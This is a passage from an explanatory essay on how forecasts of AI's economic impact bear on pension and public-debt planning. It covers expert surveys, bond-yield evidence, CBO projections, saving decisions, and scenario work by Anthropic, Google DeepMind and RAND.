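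The explanation is hard to test because anyone can call an argument weak once it has failed to persuade, a problem acknowledged in the Asterisk essay. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* gives a more specific explanation, that economists take bottlenecks in production seriously and AI researchers do not. If so, the two camps disagree about a factual question, how easily machines can replace the last human workers, and evidence from industries that have nearly replaced all of theirs might settle it. Both explanations could be true, since people without that evidence would also have to rely on their starting beliefs about bottlenecks.

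Events have begun to bring experts and superforecasters closer together, after argument failed to. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel rates AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity scores 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap roughly halved in nine months. The institute also asked when AI would outperform top professionals at nearly all desk work for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100, most likely around 2050. The superforecasters gave the same chance and a median date of 2047.

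The narrowing suggests that both kinds of forecaster are willing to revise their forecasts when they see AI do something new. It does not show that the old gap between 2.5 and 25 per cent has closed, because that panel is different from the 2022 group and was asked about something other than growth. On average, experts now see an 11 per cent chance that AI will be as important as the rise of humans, the top of the scale, by the time the worker in the pension scheme is 39.

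### Using a median and a wide tail

Economists are least sure about growth if AI advances rapidly, which is also when planning would matter most. Their median forecasts for that scenario give an 80 per cent chance that growth around 2050 will be between 1 and 7 per cent a year. Over a 42-year working life, an economy growing by 1 per cent a year would reach about 1.5 times its present size, while one growing by 7 per cent would reach about 17 times.

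Even this range may not extend high enough. To pool the forecasts, Karger and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each person's answers and treated growth above 10 per cent as 10 per cent. A normal curve through the economists' medians gives growth of 15 per cent a chance of less than 1 in 50,000. That tiny number comes from the curve's shape, because respondents supplied only three points on it. The questions also concerned five-year averages. One year of 15 per cent growth and four of 2.5 per cent would average 4.9 per cent, so MacAskill could win a bet like his while average growth stayed well inside the range economists already think plausible.

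Planning for the average outcome instead of the median would not help. Suppose there is a 97.5 per cent chance that the economy grows 2.5 per cent a year until 2068, and a 2.5 per cent chance that it grows 15 per cent a year. The median outcome is an economy 2.8 times its present size. The average is 11.6 times, because 15 per cent annual growth would make the economy 354 times larger. A ministry that budgeted for the average would be badly wrong in either case.

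A median forecast is a good guide when overestimates and underestimates do about equal harm, as when a ministry decides how much office space to rent, but a bad one when the harm lies at one end. If pay per worker does not change, contributions in 2050 would be 6 per cent below today's level at the economists' median forecast for labour force participation, and 11 per cent below at their median for the rapid AI scenario. If participation fell to 45 per cent, contributions would be 27 per cent lower than today. The economists' pooled forecast gives about a 14 per cent chance of participation below 45 per cent in the rapid AI scenario, and they give that scenario a 14 per cent chance, so the chance of both is about 2 per cent.

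A risk of that size justifies cheap preparations, such as legislating in advance which other revenue would cover a shortfall, but not a much higher contribution rate now. Karger and colleagues similarly warn policymakers against planning only for the median forecast, since ordinary adjustments may be enough if AI progresses slowly but quite inadequate if it progresses faster.

Despite wide uncertainty, the economists also compared policies. Assuming rapid AI progress, they expected a guaranteed public job for anyone who wants one to raise labour force participation in 2030 by 2 percentage points, and paid retraining to raise it by 1. They expected a basic income of $1,000 a month to lower it by 2. Yet about 72 per cent of them supported retraining and only 14 per cent supported the job guarantee, which 57 per cent of the public wanted. Several economists doubted that people could retrain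 as fast as AI was advancing, so a government that chose retraining would need to check regularly whether graduates were finding work.

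## Long-term bonds, public debt and pension projections

An investor who buys a 30-year government bond is also forecasting, and loses money if the forecast is wrong. In standard economic theory, people who expect very fast growth or a catastrophe demand a higher interest rate. Some economists therefore look at bond markets for signs that investors expect AI to transform the world. Interest rates also affect how much debt a government can carry until 2068, when the worker in the pension scheme retires.

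### How expected growth reaches interest rates

The real interest rate is the return on a loan after inflation. In the simplest model,

r = ρ + γg.

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the yearly growth of spending per person, and ρ is impatience, the return people would want for waiting a year if they expected to be no richer. The symbol γ measures how quickly the value people place on an extra dollar falls as they get richer. If γ is 1, a person who becomes ten times richer values an extra dollar a tenth as much.

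With ρ at 1 per cent and γ at 1, growth of 2 per cent gives an interest rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 10 per cent gives a rate of 11 per cent. People who expect to be much richer want to spend some of that wealth now, so they save less and borrow more, which pushes the rate up. Expecting a catastrophe raises ρ. If people see a 1 per cent chance each year that humanity will die out, they want an interest rate roughly one percentage point higher before they will lend, because they may not live to be repaid.

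Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, turned this into a test for two kinds of AI, one that makes the world economy grow by more than 30 per cent a year and one that kills everyone. By the formula, growth of 30 per cent would mean a real interest rate of 31 per cent. In the blog post that became the paper, they noted that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They argued that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not reflected in interest rates.

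Investors have a motive to predict long-term interest rates correctly. A promise to pay $100 in thirty years is worth $41.20 today at 3 per cent interest and $4.37 at 11 per cent. Anyone who foresaw a rise from 3 to 11 per cent could borrow such bonds, sell them, buy them back after the price fell and keep almost nine tenths of the sale price.

Some evidence suggests that growth and interest rates move together. Chow and colleagues measured real interest rates using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to be followed by higher growth over the next 10 to 20 years. But none of these economies came close to 30 per cent growth, so the data cannot show what would happen if investors expected it.

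A low interest rate means that investors do not regard explosive growth as certain, but it is poor evidence that they think it very unlikely. Suppose they see a 20 per cent chance that growth will be 10 per cent a year for thirty years, and otherwise expect 2 per cent. The $100 promise is then worth 0.8 × $41.20 + 0.2 × $4.37, or $33.83, a yield of 3.7 per cent. Even if fast growth made people so rich, or was so deadly, that the bond became worthless, the yield would be only 3.8 per cent. In 2022 the median AI expert gave a 25 per cent chance of explosive growth by 2100. If investors saw the same chance of the bond becoming worthless, the yield would rise by only about one percentage point.

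### What yields do when AI improves

Estimates of America's natural interest rate, the short-term real rate expected once temporary disturbances have passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tested whether AI was the reason by adding up the changes in four estimates based on bond prices over the three days around each major AI release. If news about AI had caused the rise, the totals should have been close to plus one point, but they were between minus 0.23 and minus 0.35. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the overall increase a puzzle.

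Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, also found that yields fall when AI improves. They studied 30 AI releases by four companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. To see whether chance could explain this, they drew 5,000 random sets of dates from the same years, and few of those sets showed falls as large. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases when forecasters on Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier, and yields did not clearly change around the other 13.

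Under the simple formula, a lower yield means that investors expect slower growth, a smaller chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless plenty), or both. An earlier version of the paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), explains that bond prices don't show whether investors expect "doom" or "bliss", because a bond payment is useless both to the dead and to people who have everything they want.

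Taken literally, with γ at 2, the falls mean that an average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Thirty such releases would remove about 1.5 points, most of the usual growth in American income per person. Investors are unlikely to have drawn this conclusion from good news about AI, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations.

### Why faster growth might leave yields low

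The people who buy bonds may not share in the growth. If the economy grows by 10 per cent a year while their spending shrinks by 1 per cent, the formula gives an interest rate of zero. The economist Caleb Maresca has modelled this kind of split between households. According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in his model rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the rate on safe loans falls almost to zero.

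Uncertainty can have the same effect, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. Chow and colleagues give a version of the formula that allows for this:

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²v,

where v is the variance of growth, a measure of how widely it might differ from what people expect. Take γ = 3, and suppose AI raises expected growth from 2 to 4 per cent. That alone adds 6 percentage points to the interest rate. If AI also raises the standard deviation of growth (the square root of v) from 2 to 12 per cent, the last term subtracts an extra 6.3 points, and the rate falls slightly even though expected growth has doubled. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that uncertainty explained the falls they measured, but it could still matter for the level of yields.

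Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues accept one form of this point. If AI creates new goods that rich people strongly want, such as extra decades of healthy life, money will keep its value for them and they will continue to save. The same holds for people who care mainly about keeping up with their neighbours.

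Hanno Lustig, Howard Kung and James Paron argue in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that good news about AI could also make government bonds safer. When productivity growth slows by 0.1 percentage points a year for a decade, official rules of thumb imply that the American government loses $572 billion in revenue but saves only $43 billion on benefits and similar programmes. Faster growth does the reverse, so investors may accept a lower yield because the government's finances are healthier. However, Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of insurance against an American default mostly did not react to the releases, which counts against this argument.

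Fear of losing out to AI could raise the price of shares as well. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, imagines a singularity in which total spending rises by half while ordinary investors' share of it halves, leaving them with 25 per cent less. AI companies' dividends grow fastest at that moment, so their shares partly insure investors against the loss. If the chance of a singularity is 1 per cent a year, with no risk of extinction, investors pay 26.5 times yearly dividends for AI shares and 13.3 times for others. Such investors would also pay more for a safe bond, which would lower its yield. AI agents wrote most of the paper, and Chen warns in the preface that its result about when households would block AI development is wrong as written, but the point about insurance does not depend on that result.

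Central bankers also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch report that Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, expects AI to raise the natural rate, while Kevin Warsh, its chair, thinks AI will hold down inflation and allow lower rates. A pension ministry should therefore not be reassured by low yields, since investors who feared a singularity might also push yields down.

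### What official forecasters assume

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget projections for the American legislature, assumes that AI will have very little effect on the economy. Its ten-year forecast includes faster productivity growth from generative AI (CBO, 2026), which AEI, a Washington think tank, puts at 0.1 percentage points a year. That makes the economy about 1 per cent larger in 2036. CBO has not published a figure for AI in later decades. It expects federal debt to rise from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 120 per cent in 2036. *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO’s Long-Term Outlook*, by CRFB, a group that campaigns for smaller deficits, reports that CBO projects debt of 175 per cent by 2056.

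Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, worked out how larger effects would change this projection. They started from CBO's assumption that total factor productivity, the output businesses get from given amounts of labour and capital, will grow by an average of 1.1 per cent a year for thirty years.

| Extra productivity growth a year | Workers | Who receives the extra income | Debt in 2056, % of GDP |
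|---|---|---|---|
| None | As CBO projects | – | 175 |
| 0.5 points | As CBO projects | Everyone, in proportion | 136 |
| 0.5 points | As CBO projects, or 2% fewer | The richest fifth | 126 |
| 1 point | 6% fewer | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126 |
| 1 point | 6% fewer | Workers and owners of capital in the richest fifth | 81 |

The two rows with 6 per cent fewer workers have the same growth, but their debts differ by 45 per cent of GDP because of how the extra income is taxed. Dynan and colleagues assume that the government would collect about 15 per cent of that income if it all went to capital, compared with the 25.9 per cent that the richest fifth pay on average. Doubling the productivity boost therefore does not reduce debt any further if capital takes all the gains.

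Even the 39-point improvement in the 136 per cent row is less secure than it looks. About 30 points come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy, because retired people's pensions rise only with prices and fewer people are poor enough to qualify for help. Higher tax revenue contributes only 2 points. Dynan and colleagues doubt that voters would accept such slow spending growth for thirty years, because Congress has usually kept much of its spending roughly constant as a share of GDP.

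Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility tests how faster productivity growth would affect public debt, without modelling AI. In September 2024 it projected that debt would rise to about 270 per cent of GDP in fifty years if productivity grew by 1.5 per cent a year, but would stay below 100 per cent if productivity grew by 2.5 per cent. In November 2025 the office cut its medium-term forecast of productivity growth from 1.3 to 1.0 per cent.

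The trustees of Social Security, the American state pension, look 75 years ahead, which covers the rest of the life of almost any worker who is 25 in 2026. Their 2025 report assumed long-run productivity growth of 1.63 per cent a year, with alternatives of 1.33 and 1.93 per cent and no separate case for AI. Over 75 years, those rates multiply output per hour by between 2.7 and 4.2. A single decade of 10 per cent growth, with 1.63 per cent in every other year, would multiply it by 7.4. The trustees' range covers ordinary variation in productivity growth, but a singularity would fall far outside it.

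### The debt under slow and fast growth

A government's debt, as a share of GDP, follows a short equation:

next year's debt = this year's debt × (1 + r)/(1 + g) + primary deficit.

The primary deficit is the government's borrowing before interest payments. Interest makes the debt larger, and growth makes it smaller relative to the economy. If r always equals g plus 1 per cent, as in the earlier example, these two effects nearly cancel out, however fast the economy grows.

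The table starts with debt equal to GDP and adds a primary deficit of 2 per cent of GDP every year, close to the 2.1 per cent that CBO projects for 2036. Population stays constant.

| Case | Growth | Interest on new debt | Debt after 30 years, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow growth | 2% | 3% | 203 |
| Fast growth, all debt at the new rate | 10% | 11% | 200 |
| Fast growth, old debt fixed at 3% for six years | 10% | 11% | 152 |
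| The same, but workers' share of income falls from 60 to 40% | 10% | 11% | 221 |
| Fast growth, interest rates do not rise | 10% | 3% | 41 |

Growth five times as fast barely changes debt as a share of GDP if the government pays the new interest rate on everything it owes. The government gains more if its existing loans keep their old rate. American government debt has an average maturity of about six years, so the third case fixes the old rate for that long. In those six years the old debt falls from 100 to 67 per cent of GDP, because the economy grows by 10 per cent a year while the debt grows by only 3 per cent.

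When the rate jumps from 3 to 11 per cent, holders of a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end lose 89 per cent of its market value. That need not hurt a pension fund that has promised pensions linked to prices and holds inflation-linked bonds to match, since the bonds still cover the pensions as they fall due. A fund that has promised a fraction of future wages risks a shortfall, because wages may grow far faster than the payments from its bonds.

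The fall in workers' share of income more than offsets the government's gain. The fourth case assumes that the state takes 25 per cent of wages but only 15 per cent of capital income, so the shift from wages to capital income lowers its revenue from 21 to 19 per cent of GDP and doubles the primary deficit. A government could avoid this by taxing capital more heavily, though Dynan and colleagues warn that this would discourage investment and that capital can move abroad.

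Whether interest rates would rise with growth determines which of these cases is most realistic. CBO assumes that rates rise by roughly as much as productivity growth. Dynan and colleagues find that debt in the 136 per cent scenario would be lower by a further 12 per cent of GDP if rates did not rise at all. Spending decisions could matter more than either assumption. If real public spending grew by 5 per cent a year while the economy grew by 10 per cent, spending would halve as a share of GDP in 15 years, and the government could soon repay all its debt.

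### Pensions in a fast-growing economy

Growth helps a state pension scheme only if pensions lag behind wages. American pensions are based on past wages at the start and then rise with prices. Suppose each pension starts at half the average wage, as in the earlier example, and there are equal numbers of pensioners at every age from 67 to 90. If wages grow by 2 per cent a year faster than prices, the average pension is about 40 per cent of the average wage. If they grow by 5 per cent a year faster, it is about 30 per cent. With two workers for every pensioner, the faster growth lowers the contribution rate needed from about 20 to 15 per cent of pay.

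In Britain the basic rule has been to raise pensions each year at least as fast as earnings. Under that rule the average pension in the example stays at half the average wage, so pensioners share in any boom, but contributions have to be 25 per cent of pay at either growth rate.

Social Security collects most of its money from a tax on pay, so if all the gains go to capital, AI can weaken the pension fund even while it reduces the national debt. Dynan and colleagues point out that a government facing lasting job losses might want to lower the pension age so that older workers free up jobs for younger ones. Governments with ageing populations have been raising it, so a ministry that set the pension age decades ahead could move it in the wrong direction.

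Some pension problems will arrive too soon for AI to solve. The American Enterprise Institute reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects Social Security's retirement trust fund to run out of reserves in 2032. Unless Congress acts, the law will then limit benefits to what the program collects.

### Whether to save for retirement

In January 2026 Elon Musk told listeners of Peter Diamandis's podcast *Moonshots* not to worry about "squirreling money away" for retirement in 10 or 20 years, because "it won't matter" if the speakers' predictions of abundance from AI come true. The remark could be advice to people who will retire within 20 years, or a claim that savings will have lost their importance by then. Either way, a listener has to weigh the harm of saving needlessly against the harm of wrongly not saving.

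Suppose the 25-year-old worker has constant pay, earns a real return of 3 per cent on savings, and can either start saving a tenth of that pay now or wait 20 years to see whether Musk is right.

| | Abundance arrives by 2046 | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Saves 10% of pay from age 25 | Has lived on 90% of pay for 20 years, and owns savings worth 2.7 years' pay | Retires at 67 on half of pay, besides any state pension |
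| Saves nothing until age 45 | Has spent everything and needs no savings | Must save 27% of pay from 45 to 67 to get the same income |

With γ at 1, as in the first interest-rate example, waiting is better only if the chance of abundance by 2046 is above about 54 per cent, even if abundance would make savings worthless. The threshold is higher for older people because they have less time to catch up. It is about 79 per cent for someone of 47 who has no savings and can expect a state pension of 30 per cent of pay.

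These thresholds are too low if AI makes the economy rich without making everyone rich. In Hanson's upload economy, Maresca's model and the scenarios where all the gains go to capital, people who own nothing but their labour do worst, and savings are worth most to them. Musk's advice is sound only if machines produce plenty and someone shares it with people who own no machines.

Governments could share the gains. Chen considers a singularity in which total spending rises tenfold but ordinary households' spending halves. A 30 per cent tax on the spending of AI owners would raise those households' spending to 3.5 times its level before the singularity, even if the government wasted more than a quarter of the revenue. But no country has passed such a tax, and a worker who stops saving today is relying on a future parliament to do so.

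If most people believed Musk, they would save less and borrow more, and real interest rates would rise. A worker who ignored his advice and lent at 11 per cent would then turn each dollar into eight in 20 years.

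## Plans built for several AI futures at once

Bond prices, surveys and bets have not given a pension ministry a forecast it can rely on, so it could look for measures that would work tolerably well whether AI changes very little or nearly everything. In 2026 economists at Anthropic, researchers at Google DeepMind, and RAND, an American research institute that advises governments, published work that could help with such planning.

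### How much prediction a plan needs

In a 2001 paper on the social effects of nanotechnology, Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz argued that "preparation for the future obviously does not require accurate prediction". They thought a society needs a base of knowledge, an ability to learn from experience, close attention to the present, and healthy institutions that can adapt in time.

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, replied that everything on this list depends on prediction. Experience helps only if its lessons will still apply, and attention to the present helps only if we can learn from it about what comes next. Someone also has to predict which institutions will adapt well. Bostrom accepted that flexible plans, and policies that work in many circumstances, are often sensible, but he warned that people may be heading towards traps they can avoid only through foresight.

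Much of this disagreement is about what counts as an "accurate" prediction. A ministry that funds pensions by taxing both wages and profits does not need to know which will grow faster, but it does need to predict that the state will still be able to tax them.

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, all then at RAND, turned the search for such policies into a procedure now called robust decision making. Analysts start with a policy instead of a forecast, and use a computer to test it in a very large number of possible futures. Then they look for what the failures have in common. Suppose a pension scheme fails in 900 of 10,000 runs, and in 850 of those failures the workers' share of national income has fallen below 45 per cent. The ministry can then change the scheme to guard against such a fall and run the test again.

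A plan can also change as evidence comes in. A trigger point is a preset measurement at which a government takes a step it has already agreed on. The invented scores below illustrate how a ministry might compare a trigger with two simpler policies. A score of 100 is the best possible result. The number in brackets is the regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best one for that future.

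| Policy (illustration only) | AI changes little | Wages lag behind profits | Wages collapse | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund pensions from wages only | 100 (0) | 75 (10) | 10 (65) | 65 |
| Tax profits as well, starting now | 80 (20) | 85 (0) | 75 (0) | 20 |
| Fund from wages, but tax profits after a trigger point | 95 (5) | 80 (5) | 60 (15) | 15 |

The trigger is the least-regret choice because, although it is never the best policy, it is at most 15 points behind the best one in each of the three futures.

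The table contains no probabilities, but a ministry that ignored them could choose badly. With the middle column left out, the trigger does 5 points worse than funding pensions from wages alone if AI changes little, and 50 points better if wages collapse. It therefore does better on average only if the chance of a collapse is above about 9 per cent.

The choice can also depend on a policy that the ministry rejects. Suppose someone proposes a public fund that buys shares, which would score 40, 60 and 95. The ministry rejects the fund because its largest regret is 60. But including it raises the best score in the last column from 75 to 95, which increases the trigger's largest regret to 35. The largest regret from taxing profits now is still 20, so that becomes the least-regret choice, even though neither policy's scores have changed. A regret table is therefore better for finding a policy's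 weak spots than for choosing which policy to adopt.

### Three American economies in 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, built for Anthropic's research institute, that turns assumptions about AI into figures for growth, pay and jobs. The paper attaches no probabilities to its three scenarios and says that they are not predictions. Peter McCrory, one of the economists involved, told Axios that such modelling is valuable partly because people can use it for scenario planning (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026).

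The model divides work into tasks. AI can do only tasks in management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ about 62 per cent of American workers. Korinek and colleagues call these workers cognitive. In the middle scenario, called substantial, AI can do 30 per cent of the economy's tasks by 2030, and firms use it 40 per cent of the time when it could do the job. AI therefore does 12 per cent of all work. Each use raises output by about 57 per cent, or 0.45 on the logarithmic scale in the model, and labour starts with 60 per cent of national income. The gain in productivity is then roughly

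0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032,

or about 3 per cent. GDP rises by more than this because firms also add capital.

When AI takes over a task completely, the money that used to pay a person to do it goes to the owners of capital. Firms then want more chips and data centres. These take time to build, so the return on capital rises and workers receive less of the gain.

Unemployment rises because pay in cognitive jobs falls too slowly for firms to keep everyone on. The people they lay off have to look for other work, and a software engineer needs time to retrain as an electrician. The table gives the results for the start of 2030.

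| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done by AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total pay, compared with no AI | – | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
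| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, MacAskill would win his bet on explosive growth, yet total pay would be almost the same as without AI, because workers would receive three-quarters of their old share of an economy that is a third larger. A pension scheme that takes a fixed percentage of wages would therefore collect about as much as it had planned. It would run short of money only if it had promised pensions that keep up with national income.

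This result depends heavily on how easily the economy can add capital, which nobody has measured well. Average pay in the extreme scenario is 9.7 per cent higher than without AI. If capital arrives much more slowly, pay is 9.2 per cent lower than without AI, and if firms can get all the capital they want without its return rising, pay is 30.1 per cent higher. Even if the ministry knew which scenario was coming, it might not know whether contributions would rise or fall.

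Some combinations of assumptions are also harder to manage than any of the three scenarios. In one that Korinek and colleagues describe in a footnote, AI is as capable and widely used as in the substantial scenario but replaces workers as thoroughly as in the extreme one, and capital is slow to arrive. GDP is only 7.2 per cent higher than without AI, and total pay is lower. Compensating cognitive workers for their losses would take 84 per cent of the economy's gain, compared with a little over a third in the extreme scenario. A ministry that prepared only for the three named scenarios would miss this combination. Analysts using robust decision making should find it, because they try thousands of combinations.

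Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do and how people would use it. When they ran the answers through the model, the median result was an economy 8.6 per cent larger by 2030 than without AI, which implies average growth of a little over 3.5 per cent a year from 2025. Karger and colleagues had asked members of the public to forecast growth directly, and the median answer was 2.4 per cent. People may not realise how much growth their beliefs about AI imply, or the model may overestimate it.

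### Choosing what to watch

Anthropic has begun to match policies to outcomes. One of its pages sorts policy ideas by how large AI's effects turn out to be, starting with those it suggests for nearly all scenarios. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* links some measures to unemployment. At 10 per cent unemployment, the company would give priority to more generous unemployment insurance and to help for affected industries and people's basic needs. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, it would look for new taxes and ways to share the revenue, such as a basic income or a public investment fund, though it is less certain about what would work in that case.

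Unemployment could be a poor trigger for policy. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario on the assumption that pay adjusts immediately. Cognitive workers' pay was 42 per cent lower than without AI, but overall unemployment was only 3.1 per cent, below its normal level. A government that watched only unemployment would not act even as pay in most office jobs fell sharply.

A trigger can also be too slow. One trigger based on Nordhaus's tests is to review a pension scheme after the capital share has risen quickly for five years. In the extreme scenario, workers' share of income falls by 15 points in less than five years, so a ministry that started counting in 2026 would still be waiting to review the scheme in 2030.

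The share of work that AI does should change earlier. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could do 14 per cent of the economy's tasks and that firms used it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4 per cent of all work. The curves in their model imply that this share will reach 1.9 per cent by mid-2027 in the modest scenario, 2.8 per cent in the substantial one and 4.5 per cent in the extreme one. The estimate relies partly on records of how people use Claude, and errors could easily hide the difference between 1.9 and 2.8 per cent. A rise to 4.5 per cent would be easier to detect, and a statistics office could check for it every few months.

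### Google DeepMind's case for a negative income tax

Google DeepMind researchers have assessed policies in two works titled *Economic Policy for AGI*. One is an essay by two of the company's economists, Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas, who has bet against explosive growth. Jacobs and Imas (2026) compare eleven policies for a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. They consider each policy's effects on people's welfare and resilience, its effects on their agency and democratic power, its feasibility, and its durability across scenarios.

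*Economic Policy for AGI* covers twenty-four policies on work, welfare and tax. Its scenarios range from mild disruption to a theoretical economy that no longer needs human labour. The researchers recommend a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, with government support for selected industries.

This recommendation came from an automated evaluation by multiple AI agents. In a typical system of this kind, one agent predicts what a policy would do in a given scenario, others look for flaws, and another scores the result. Software repeats this for every combination of policy and scenario. Twenty-four policies and five scenarios, for example, would require 120 assessments, which might take a panel of economists months.

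Automation makes it practical to cover many combinations, but the resulting scores are not independent. Agents that run on the same AI model are likely to share its mistakes, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten economists working separately. Nobody can check the most extreme scores against experience, because no economy has ever run without human labour. Human experts could score a sample of the policies without seeing the agents' results, which would at least show where their scores differ from the agents'.

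A negative income tax pays money to people whose income is below a certain level. Suppose the state guarantees $12,000 a year and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar a person earns. Someone with no income receives $12,000, someone who earns $10,000 receives $7,000, and payments stop once earnings reach $24,000. If a worker loses their job to AI, their payment rises without a new law or proof that AI was the cause. If AI changes little, the state pays little. The policy can therefore stay in place in either case, as long as the state can raise the money.

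Suppose there are 100 adults, each of whom either earns $60,000 a year or has no income, and the state taxes wages to pay a guaranteed $12,000 a year to each adult with no income. If 10 have no income, the payments cost 2.2 per cent of total pay. If 50 have none, they cost 20 per cent. If 90 have none, they cost $1.08 million a year while total pay is only $600,000, so no tax on wages could cover them.

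Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, reach a similar conclusion about funding. They compare policies across three stages, in which AI is first a tool that people use, then replaces workers in some essential tasks, and finally replaces them in all essential tasks. In the last stage, the economy can grow only as fast as people or machines add physical capital such as chips and robots, and nearly all income goes to the owners of that capital. Growiec and colleagues argue that only policies aimed at capital would then reduce inequality. A government could give everyone a share of the capital, or tax capital income to fund a basic income that rises with it.

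A negative income tax could meet much of this condition if the state paid for it by taxing capital. The guarantee would also have to grow with the economy, because one that rose only with prices would fall behind, as price-linked pensions do.

The same policy may not work in every country. Growiec and colleagues point out that when foreigners own a country's AI, the income it earns can leave the country. For residents, this has the same effect on inequality as if autonomous AI systems kept the income. A country with few AI companies or data centres may therefore be unable to fund a guarantee that the United States could afford.

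### Rehearsing an economic crisis

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma and colleagues, 2026) draws on 26 tabletop games, held between April 2025 and May 2026, in which people from government, business and civil society responded to an imagined crisis. The games used two scenarios, one about an economic crisis and one about business and civil society. An earlier *Infinite Potential* report, about a different scenario, explains the format (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Players face an urgent crisis that is also a sign of larger changes to come, and a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads them through it.

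Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. Sytsma and colleagues conclude that the disruption could outpace every tool the American government now has. They also list capabilities and pre-written playbooks that players thought the country would need.

The agreement among players is weak evidence that jobs will disappear quickly, because the designers had chosen scenarios about severe disruption. It is better evidence about what officials would find missing in such a crisis. Most American states, for example, pay unemployment insurance for up to 26 weeks, but the median adult in Anthropic's survey expected a worker displaced by AI to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation. At that pace, many people would run out of benefits before finding work, even if the system handled every claim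 on time.

### Futures outside the model

People can prepare only for scenarios that someone has thought of and included. Korinek and colleagues leave out catastrophes, politics, recessions and financial crises, and acknowledge that any of these could matter in all three of their scenarios. Gizmodo complained that the outcomes missing from Anthropic's chart were probably as noteworthy as those on it. A financial crisis could be especially awkward for the ministry because it could raise unemployment and reduce tax revenue before AI had produced any large gains.

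The model also cannot produce a singularity, because the new ideas that AI helps researchers find do not make AI any better at automating work. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 per cent larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues note that other economists' models, with stronger feedback, do produce explosions. Korinek and colleagues end their scenarios at 2030, mainly because they do not allow for rapid progress in robots. The worker who joined the pension scheme at 25 will be 29 that year, with 38 years of contributions left.

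The Anthropic model also assumes that today's institutions stay in place. In it, workers look for jobs and owners of capital keep their returns under rules much like those of 2026. But a government facing 12 per cent unemployment might restrict layoffs, nationalise data centres or lose an election to a party that promised such measures. Any of these would change growth and pay, and therefore the figures the government had used for planning.

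Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have a financial interest in the subject, since they sell the technology whose effects they describe. Investors may like scenarios in which AI transforms the economy, and both companies may prefer policies that leave taxpayers to pay for the disruption. The DeepMind Institute, which published the essay by Jacobs and Imas, describes its essays as conversation starters, not Google's official view. RAND funded its study itself.

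Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* presents its scenarios to the public and links to a tool that lets readers change the inputs, so outsiders can check some of the assumptions. The economist Alex Tabarrok used the underlying code to extend the results to ten years. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), he found that workers as a group would need compensation only in the modest scenario, because in the others the economy grows enough to make up for their smaller share. But changing the inputs cannot show the effects of a war or a banking collapse, because the model leaves them out.

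### Money and legal power

A policy that does well in every scenario in a regret table may still fail if the state cannot pay for it. Korinek and colleagues calculate that in the extreme scenario, keeping cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI would cost about 9 per cent of GDP. They compare this to Social Security and Medicare combined, and say no government has ever made transfers this large in response to new technology.

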